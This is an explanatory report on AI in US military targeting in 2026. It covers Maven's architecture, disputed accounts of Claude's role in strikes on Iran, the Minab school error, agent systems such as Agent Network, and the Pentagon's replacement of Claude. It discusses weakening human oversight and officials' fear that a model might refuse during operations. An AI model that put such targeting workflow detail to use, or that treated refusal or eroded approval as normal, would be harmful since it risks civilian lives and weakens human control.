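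Palantir's data platform brings the results together by turning sensor feeds into records on one map that all its users share. Many sensors produce data in formats that other systems cannot read, and analysts once relied partly on printouts from terminals in different places.

The language model connects through Palantir's AI Platform, the scaffold the company announced for Claude in November 2024. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe three tools. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code.

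On screen, an operator can select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the options, using limits such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

The approval chain consists of people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units. The department's policy requires people to select every target.

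### One target record

Suppose a drone films a truck parked beside a warehouse. The steps in this example follow public documents and demonstrations. An image model labels the truck as a missile launcher, and an analyst looks at the picture and agrees. The platform then creates a record with the label, position and time, all before the language model is used.

The analyst then asks whether anything similar has appeared there this month and what the warehouse is. A commercial model's weights cannot contain the answer, because the drone took the picture minutes ago and the other information is classified. Retrieval might find two earlier sightings, an intercepted call and an intelligence database entry for the warehouse. The model then combines them into a paragraph. CSIS describes a similar example from a March 2026 Palantir blog post, in which detections from an outside AI system entered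 Maven and software agents answered questions about them.

If the analyst asks how to strike the launcher, the model can pass the request on and put the result into words. The fuel levels and positions come from live data on friendly forces. The weaponeer, the lawyer and the commander then do their work. After a strike, new imagery is used to update the record.

| What the record needs | Where it comes from |
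|---|---|
| Identity of the truck | Image model, then an analyst |
| Earlier sightings, history of the warehouse | Retrieved records |
| Protected buildings nearby | No-strike list, if someone has connected it |
| Aircraft that can reach the launcher | Force data and the recommendation algorithm |
| Interpreting the question, wording the summary | Language model's weights |
| Decision to strike | Commander |

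Palantir demonstrated much the same workflow in a 2023 video, more than a year before it brought Claude to classified networks. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* describes how an operator in the video receives an alert about enemy equipment and uses a chatbot to request details, send a drone and generate plans of attack. *A military chatbot can create battle plans* names three of the language models involved, all open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. At least one was fine-tuned on data that Palantir did not identify. The video is evidence that Palantir designed the workflow before it had Claude, and designed it so that customers could replace the language model. CSIS notes that the video illustrated planned features, so it does not show that the system worked.

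### The count of targets

The Washington Post reported in early March that American forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pakistani newspaper The News ran a version of that report, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), in which three unnamed people familiar with Maven said the system helped with real-time targeting and with setting priorities. Two of them said that most parts of the military used Claude and Maven together every day. That version names no source for the count of 1,000, while the later totals came from officials.

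| Period | Targets | Who gave the figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | Washington Post | 1,000 |
| Up to 11 March | Over 5,500 | Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command | About 460 |
| First 38 days | Over 13,000 | White House | About 340 |

Cooper gave his figure in a video on 11 March, which also contained the first official description of AI in the campaign's targeting to draw wide attention. He said that AI tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that he named no system. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports similar remarks he made at the Pentagon on 16 April.

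Klare recounts that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" and that commanders could now identify a target, choose a course of action and act on it in one place. In September, Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials have confirmed on the record that Maven played a part in the campaign, but the detailed claims about Claude come mostly from anonymous sources in press reports.

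### Conflicting accounts of Claude's part

The broadest claim comes from the same Washington Post report. Reece (2026) quotes two of the unnamed people as saying that, during planning, "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. They were describing the combined system. Some retellings dropped that qualification, including the headline of Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. Klare also attributes ranked lists to the combined system and adds that it could review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes, but he gives no source for that passage.

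Defense One describes a much smaller role for Claude. Drawing again on Joshi, it reports that Claude did not recommend targets directly, but helped the other modules and models work together and served as a sophisticated interface for the operator. Start Magazine's *How Anthropic, Palantir and Starlink helped the US and Israel attack Iran* mentions press reports that Claude helped to identify and prioritise targets, then cites sources who said its role was limited to processing data and supporting strategy, with outputs such as operational summaries and threat assessments. Missy Cummings, a former Palantir adviser, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in the war's first days only that the military might already have used Claude to plan strikes.

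These accounts may describe the same events. For example, a planner might ask for every air-defence radar near a flight path, most important first. Claude would turn the request into a database query, other software would return the records, and Claude would present them as a list. It would be fair for the planner to say that Claude suggested and ranked the targets, and for an engineer to say that it operated an interface to a database of targets that other people had compiled. These descriptions conflict only if Claude judged each radar's importance itself instead of sorting by a priority an analyst had entered, and no public source shows whether it made such judgments.

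In June 2026 the government credited a different company's model, xAI's Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres, and the US Department of Justice wanted the court to dismiss the case. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), its lawyers cited a sworn declaration by Stanley and wrote that Grok, working through Maven, had "enabled" forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The quotation from Stanley begins with "enabled", and the lawyers supplied Grok as the subject. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* gives the same quotation with Maven as the subject.

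C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) treats the 96 hours as the war's first four days and notes that Stanley did not explain how the military used Grok. That timing is hard to reconcile with other evidence. CSIS, writing after several of Anthropic's competitors had signed agreements for classified networks, reported that Claude had powered Maven's language features until then. It also quotes the Pentagon's Emil Michael as admitting that "we were single-threaded on one vendor". Both models could have been installed, but the filing gives no details that show this, and its purpose was to convince a court that xAI's power supply mattered to national security. The evidence better supports the use of Claude than Grok in the opening days.

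It is also uncertain whether the weights were those of a commercial product. Anthropic had offered government versions of Claude since June 2025, and no public account identifies the version in Maven. Stanley's declaration, as quoted by Common Dreams, describes the Grok Gov Model as one of the "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. A derivative may have the same weights as the commercial product, as may the "special version" of Gemini on GenAI.mil.

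### How much of the speed came from the model?

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no calculation for that figure. Because the total covers the whole operation, it can't be used to determine which part was responsible for any increase.

Maven was already saving a lot of staff time before Claude was added. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Exercises are easier than war, and plenty of other technology improved in those 20 years, but Claude cannot explain the result because Palantir had not yet announced it for classified networks.

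Much of the saving probably came from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could do about 33 times as much analysis (1/0.03) without a language model. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection from someone with a stake in the project's reputation, but they fit Stanley's account of staff moving detections by hand between separate systems.

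The only public figure for the effect of language models in Maven comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's image models. The official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats the estimate. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took 50 hours takes one. If the image models came first, they saved 45 hours and the language model saved 4. In the opposite order, the language model would have saved 40 hours and the image models 9. The language model's share of the time saved therefore has no single correct figure, even if the official's numbers are exact.

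A gain in one task also shrinks when the rest of the work takes as long as before. If a fraction p of the total time goes on work that the model makes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose reading and writing reports takes 40% of the time needed to prepare a strike, and the model makes that part five times as fast. The whole process is then 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5 times as fast. Legal advice, a commander's decision and an aircraft's flight all belong to the remaining 60%.

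The number of strikes per day also depended on factors other than the software. Maven was available throughout, yet the daily average for the first 38 days was about a third of the first day's total. One likely reason is that targets were prepared in advance. The Post's sources said the system had suggested targets while the war was still a possibility, and a list compiled over weeks can supply many strikes on the first day. The military also needed enough aircraft, crews and munitions to attack 1,000 places at once. Later in the campaign, there may have been fewer targets left. President Trump said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target". The first day's total is therefore a poor measure of how fast Maven, let alone Claude, could find a new target.

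Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, whose company sells Maven, presents the war as the first large combat operation driven by AI. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes him describing targeting as "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". That process involves many documents, so a language model that finds, summarises and drafts them would save time, and Claude probably did. There is no published comparison of Maven with and without a language model, though, and the existing evidence more strongly supports the data platform, the image models and pre-war planning as the main sources of speed.

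*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns against imagining an algorithm that takes in raw data and produces a finished, approved target. It describes Maven as a host for many tools that help with particular tasks, such as tracking an object, comparing courses of action or estimating civilian damage. This is a good reason to reject claims that Claude chose the targets by itself, but it does not contradict the Post's account, because Claude could suggest targets without approving them. RUSI also accepts that the pace was new and says that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. It worries that people who work alongside much faster software may end up following it.

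### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. Defense One, citing the New York Times on the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, reports that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's target databases, apparently missed the change, so its record was about ten years out of date.

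Accounts of AI's part in the error differ. According to Klare's summary of a preliminary Central Command assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also says it is unclear whether AI played a role. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". RUSI agrees that the fault was human, and suggests that cuts to the offices responsible for preventing civilian harm made it worse. It also thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking, modelling or choosing weapons for the target. No public evidence shows that Claude handled the school's record.

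The outdated record is the best-supported part of the story, and it shows a weakness that retrieval cannot remove. If a language model receives an entry that describes a building as part of a base, it will repeat that description. Better weights would not fix the mistake, because the model's input did not include the fact that the building had become a school, and it is very unlikely that the weights contained it.

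A system can catch this kind of error only if it also has information that contradicts the record, from sources such as recent satellite pictures, a list of schools or an analyst who knows the town. A model with better weights might then detect the conflict, but only if the scaffold gives it that information. The scaffold's builders could also add an ordinary rule that blocks any target whose record nobody has checked against recent imagery.

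Selecting targets faster increases the number of such errors even when the share of bad records stays the same. If one record in 200 were wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 5 errors and a list of 13,000 about 65. Defense One argues that Central Command selected targets faster than it could verify them against the NGA's data. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody has published when planners added the school to the list or how long they spent on it. The record had been wrong for years before the war, and a slower campaign that relied on it could have hit the same building.

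Human approval also helps less if reviewers see only the record that the software used. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a policy institute in London, warned that approval could become a formality when people trust the machine's output. In a case like Minab, even an attentive reviewer would need a source other than the outdated record to find the mistake.

### Growth since the strikes

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, CSIS reports. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said in September 2026 that it had about 50,000 users in January and had since passed 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. The department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network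 for the 2027 financial year.

The Marine Corps has also widened its access to Maven. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network they have permission to use. Until then, only certain units could use it, and only on the military's SECRET network. About 5,500 marines used Maven in the month before a training event in August 2026.

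Most of these people probably do not choose targets. Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, and Stanley has listed logistics, readiness and budget data among the platform's newer uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

The clearest figure for use of the language models themselves comes from Stanley's declaration in the xAI case, as reported by C4ISRNET. He said Maven's users were processing nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, which he compared to as many as 6 million pages of text. With 50,000 to 100,000 users, that would be 60 to 120 pages per person per day, or more if only some of them have top-secret access. That is more than people read or write, but if the total includes the model's input, as token counts usually do, much of it may be text that software retrieved from the military's own records.

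## Agent Network and AI-assisted military planning

Most of the Maven uses described so far begin with a person's request. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders without being asked. Such a system could run the same weights as a chatbot, with a different scaffold determining when the model runs, what it reads and whom it alerts.

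### Running without a question

A language model runs only when software sends it an input, so an agent runs continuously only if its scaffold keeps sending inputs. A timer or an event, such as a new drone detection, can trigger each input. In the bridge example, suppose a flood report arrives at three in the morning. The scaffold passes it to a watching agent, which judges that the flood affects a planned route and records this in a shared record. The new entry triggers a planning agent, which gets alternative routes from the route planner. A checking agent then checks the bridges on those routes against their latest inspection reports. Finally, ordinary code wakes the duty officer, who accepts or rejects the new route.

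All three agents can be one model with three sets of instructions and tools. Coordinating them is called orchestration. US Army Cyber Command is dividing work in a similar way, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that people check the agents' work daily and that his staff decide step by step what the agents may do alone. For now, a human remains in the loop for everything the agents do. Eubank also said that staff retrain the agents when necessary. He may have meant that staff give them new instructions, but retraining in the literal sense would change the model's weights.

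A shared record lets agents build on each other's work, but it also spreads mistakes. If the watching agent names the wrong road, the planning agent will avoid that road, and the checking agent's review of the bridges will not reveal the mistake. The record can also become more sensitive than its sources. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described to MeriTalk a hypothetical system that reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans and works out which units will struggle over the next 60 days. No single document contains that assessment, so the access rules for the documents do not determine who may see it.

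Continuous searching also produces many false alarms. Suppose the agents read 10,000 reports a day, of which 10 matter. They catch 9 of those and wrongly flag 1% of the others. The duty officer receives about 109 alerts, of which only 8% are real. A stricter threshold would cut false alarms but miss more real events.

### What the department announced

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes Agent Network as one of seven "pace-setting" projects in the department's AI strategy. CDAO, the department's AI office, leads the work with the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and the Americas south of Mexico. The release names two contractors. Palantir supplies the command software that underpins Maven, and Lumbra, led by military and intelligence veterans, supplies orchestration software.

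The department promised "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds" and said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will also recommend courses of action, and the first uses include "predictive targeting", a term that officials did not define. The department wants a common network so that units do not each have to build their own tools.

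The release promises rigorous testing in future work but contains no test results. It credits "frontier AI companies" without naming a language model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents use commercial weights, government versions or a model trained by Palantir or Lumbra.

The department's statement about autonomy is true as long as a commander makes the choice, even if agents do all the work leading up to it. Agents could find the truck from the Maven example, connect it with two earlier sightings, predict where it will be in an hour, propose an aircraft and place the proposal at the top of the commander's screen. If the pause for approval is part of the scaffold, as in the bridge example, an engineer could also remove it without changing the weights.

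### Thunderforge and two projects in an audit

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is aimed more at the slower work of writing and testing plans. Its best-known contractor is Scale AI, which is 49% owned by Meta. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written by two Scale AI staff, criticizes American war plans for taking two years to write and often being obsolete when printed. It proposes having agents run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight so that planners can discard courses of action that fail.

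In this design, the agents prepare the inputs and the simulator computes the physics. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material published by Breaking Defense, repeats a claim that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, compared with weeks for specialist coders. The ability to write code is stored in the weights, so the language model may contribute more here than in a system that mainly retrieves records. A mistake in the scenario would affect every simulation the agents ran with it.

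It is unclear whether Thunderforge uses unmodified models. Scale AI says in *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector* that it offers "leading commercial and fine-tuned models" on unclassified, SECRET and top-secret networks. The company's wider business with the Pentagon is growing. Gokmen (2026) reports in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* that a new contract for data analysis and decision support is five times the size of one from the previous September.

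The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. It counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department and examined a small selection that included agents. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty summarised ten of the projects, two of which resemble Agent Network. In one, US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building agents that combine data from several sources behind a language-model interface. In the other, the Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions in heavy fighting when they have lost contact with their commanders.

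A battalion that cannot reach its headquarters probably cannot reach a distant data centre either. The marines' agents would then need a model small enough to run on equipment the unit carries, and the people approving its suggestions would be under fire. Agent Network's users are in regional headquarters and probably have better connections and larger staffs.

### Who measured the time saved

The most striking claims about military agents concern hours of staff work, and they mostly come from people who built or sold the software.

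| Work | Before | With agents | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber workflow, 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Captain Ryan Hetrick, whose team built the agent |
| Incident reports for the 2026 World Cup | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Hetrick |
| Mission analysis, Thunderforge | Not published | 36% faster | Unnamed research organisation, in Scale AI's marketing |

Hetrick leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, which sends developers to work beside military units. He told a conference in November 2026 that his team built the cyber agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with the soldiers who would use it. MeriTalk's report of the speech gives no number of trials, error rate or outside measurement. It is also unclear whether the 15 hours include checking the agent's output. The claim is believable for a task that is mostly collecting and reformatting data,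 but it comes from the team that built the agent. Emil Michael's claim in Fortune that AI has cut the time needed for reports to Congress "exponentially" has no baseline.

The Thunderforge figure comes from a better-designed test, if the description is accurate. *Media Monitor* mentions control groups and says output quality was equal or higher. But the figure appears in an eBook by Scale AI, and the testers are identified only as "a leading defense research organization".

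Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, also overstates the result. It applies the 36% to "strategic and operational planning time", but the test covered only mission analysis, an early stage in which a staff works out what its task requires. If mission analysis takes 30% of the total time, shortening it by 36% would shorten the whole process by about 11%.

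### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more detail about a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, in April 2025, developers and military operators spent two weeks building prototypes together, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The next two experiments compared software with people.

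| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a known target | Produce a course of action |
| Software's time | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| People's time | Not published | About 19 minutes |
| Usable options, software | About the same share as people; one tool 70% | Best tool 97% |
| Usable options, people | Not published | 48% |

In DASH 2, six companies and one military team watched crews work without help and then built tools for them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as people did alone, with similar accuracy. The department said a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its accuracy from 70% to above 90%. That potential is encouraging for a prototype made in two weeks, but it also means that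 one fault made at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations wrong.

DASH 3 set a harder task. A course of action is a sequence of steps, such as sending a bomber by a particular route with refuelling aircraft and jammers in support. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the 97% and 48% figures. It quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, as saying that his team saw no hallucinations.

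The comparison favoured the software in several ways, some of which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents and from unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The 97% was also the best tool's score, whereas the 48% was for people in general. Even if all the tools had been equally good, the top score would have exceeded the average by luck, and the Air Force did not publish the other scores.

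The developers of the winning tool had also reworked the briefing package for it by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages. The human participants had no such help. People therefore did part of the interpretation before the software started, which looks like a contribution from the scaffold. It is impossible to say how large that part was without running the same tool on the original documents.

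The results also do not show what language models can do. The Air Force did not identify the companies or describe their tools. Ohlund mentioned the risk that language models may not know military jargon, which suggests that at least some teams used them. But in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions in an hour, more than one per second, which looks more like a conventional program working through combinations of weapons and targets than a language model writing plans.

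DASH is decent evidence that software can quickly generate usable options from clean data, but it offers little evidence of how the software would perform in a real campaign. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan.

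### What a commander's approval covers

Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said Agent Network keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". DASH 3 gives some evidence that software can help that judgment. Fewer than half of the plans people made under pressure were usable, so a commander who relies only on a tired staff may have poor options too. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point.

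But a commander can only choose from the options the software shows. Over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems is about 300 per problem. With an hour for all of them, a person would have three minutes per problem and 0.6 seconds per option, so the software has to rank the options and hide most of them. If it shows three, the commander still has a real choice, but the software has already rejected about 297 others, perhaps including a plan that was slower and put fewer civilians at risk. Staff could reduce this problem by writing down their own preferred plan before seeing the software's, though that takes some of the time the software is supposed to save.

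Tadross and Jonker want to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. Having people on the loop is faster, and it lets actions proceed unless someone stops them. The Army's cyber agents still keep a person in the loop. Agent Network's description is harder to classify, because the department promises a human decision on every target but also, in MeriTalk's summary, puts people in "supervisory roles".

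War makes careful review harder. An official named Glassman told DefenseScoop (2026) that the Iran conflict had created a "highly pressurized environment" in which staff were building agents on their own. Technical experts working beside operators at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps during the same war (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times (2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*) that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision is inappropriate, instead of defaulting to the machine's judgment.

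Adding a second agent as a checker solves only part of this problem. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, that current language models do a limited amount of computation for each token they produce. He argues that they will therefore make errors on a task that needs more computation than its answer allows. Tool calls get around much of the limit, because a simulator or route planner can run for as long as the calculation takes. The limit still matters when one model checks another's plan without such a tool, because confirming that a schedule for hundreds of aircraft is the best available can take as much computation as making it.

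The number of agents also makes oversight difficult. An intelligence security official in the department, who does not work on Agent Network, was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but told Defense One that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. A common network could help, because one operator could keep the logs and switch off a faulty agent everywhere, but it could also spread a single fault to three commands at once.

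GAO's survey suggests that monitoring is already uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten include image recognition as well as agents, so the figures are not specific to Agent Network. The division responsible for the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest.

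## How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Between March and October 2026, the Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified networks with models from other companies. Maven kept its data feeds, image-recognition models and chain of human approvals, so the change is a rough natural experiment. If a system still does the same military work after its base model changes, that work does not depend on one company's weights.

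### The dispute and the deadlines

Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and argued that both uses were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior administration official also thought the limits left a large grey area, and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use separately or to have Claude unexpectedly block one.

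Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, traces his concern to the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In his account, reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic calls the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael says he warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that troops could be at risk if the software refused during a similar operation, and that the department had no other supplier.

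After the talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. The government typically reserves this designation for US adversaries (Tiron, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The bombing of Iran began on 28 February. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then issued two memos that moved the deadline (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

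| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. She would consider exemptions only where "no viable alternative exists", according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the Iran campaign. A source familiar with that work told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to sift through intelligence reports, including by summarising them and finding patterns.

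The order spread slowly. The Air Force did not issue its own version until 21 May, and in July its research laboratory asked contractors to find every use of an Anthropic product in their systems. Breaking Defense points out that this is hard because software companies build on each other's products, and a user may not know which model an application relies on.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, six days after the deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. By then two courts had reached opposite conclusions about the government's measures, but the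 ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Later that month, Michael said that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that when he was asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". This answer was narrower than the official statement and did not rule out other uses.

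### From minutes to 18 months

Early estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months. A source close to Palantir called it "simple to swap out the models", and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said the swap would take minutes. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected the military to need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months,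 as reported in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

Some of these people were estimating how long different tasks would take. An engineer can install a model in minutes, but the system around it may need months of work to become as useful as before. If Michael's "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had switched models by about 10 July, 19 weeks after Hegseth's announcement. That fits the estimate from Defense One's sources but is much faster than Saunders expected, possibly because he was describing replacing a whole system, while the Pentagon kept Maven and changed one component. The department also began approving other companies' models for classified networks during the phase-out.

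The move probably didn't happen much before July. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. Maven could have switched before the other systems, but no public document gives a date.

The BBC's sources also made the transition sound less complete than Michael did. Several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude in the week before its October statement, both for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Some described Claude as embedded in Maven, although the report does not establish that Maven still ran it that week. Their accounts and Michael's could both be true. He did not say what the 90% was a percentage of, and if he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could have included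 some of the most heavily used. "Transitioned" could also mean that a new model had become the default while some older workflows still sent requests to Claude.

### Designing for a replaceable model

Engineers call a scaffold model-agnostic if it can work with different base models. Whether it can depends a lot on its interfaces. In the bridge example, the scaffold would write each request in its own standard format, with the instructions, the retrieved records and the list of tools. A small program called an adapter translates the request into the format a supplier's model accepts, and translates the reply back. Engineers can add a supplier by writing another adapter, without changing the route planner.

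Keeping data outside the weights also makes a model easier to replace. The class of Station Bridge is in an engineering record, so any model that reads the record can use it. An army that had fine-tuned Claude on thousands of bridge assessments would have to repeat the training on the new model, because weights trained for one model do not generally work in another.

A model-agnostic scaffold often includes a router, which is code that decides which model receives each request. It could send requests for short summaries to a fast model and difficult planning questions to a slower, more capable one. Engineers can also introduce a new model gradually by having the router send it 5% of requests, then checking the answers before increasing the share. Michael seems to want this kind of arrangement. He told Vincent and other reporters that each model has different strengths depending on the mission,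 and said in March that he wanted all the suppliers on identical terms because "I need redundancy".

Palantir's 2023 demonstration with three open models suggests that the company had designed for interchangeable models well before the dispute. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products were integrated with Anthropic and would probably be integrated with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

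### What has to be redone

Even a well-designed scaffold collects details that suit one model. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people familiar with Maven who said that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Ordinary programs that Claude Code wrote will keep running without it. Prompts are more of a problem, because engineers adjust them by trial and error until they work well with a particular model, and another model may respond differently to the same wording.

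Tool calls can fail in the same way. Suppose the route planner expects a vehicle's load class as a plain number, and the old model always sent "66". The new model might send "class 66", which the planner would reject, making the fault easy to notice. A worse error would be to send "60", the vehicle's weight in tonnes, because the planner would accept it and might return a route over Mill Bridge. An adapter cannot fix this error, since the format is correct. Engineers have to find it by testing the new model on questions with known answers, then change the instructions or add a check.

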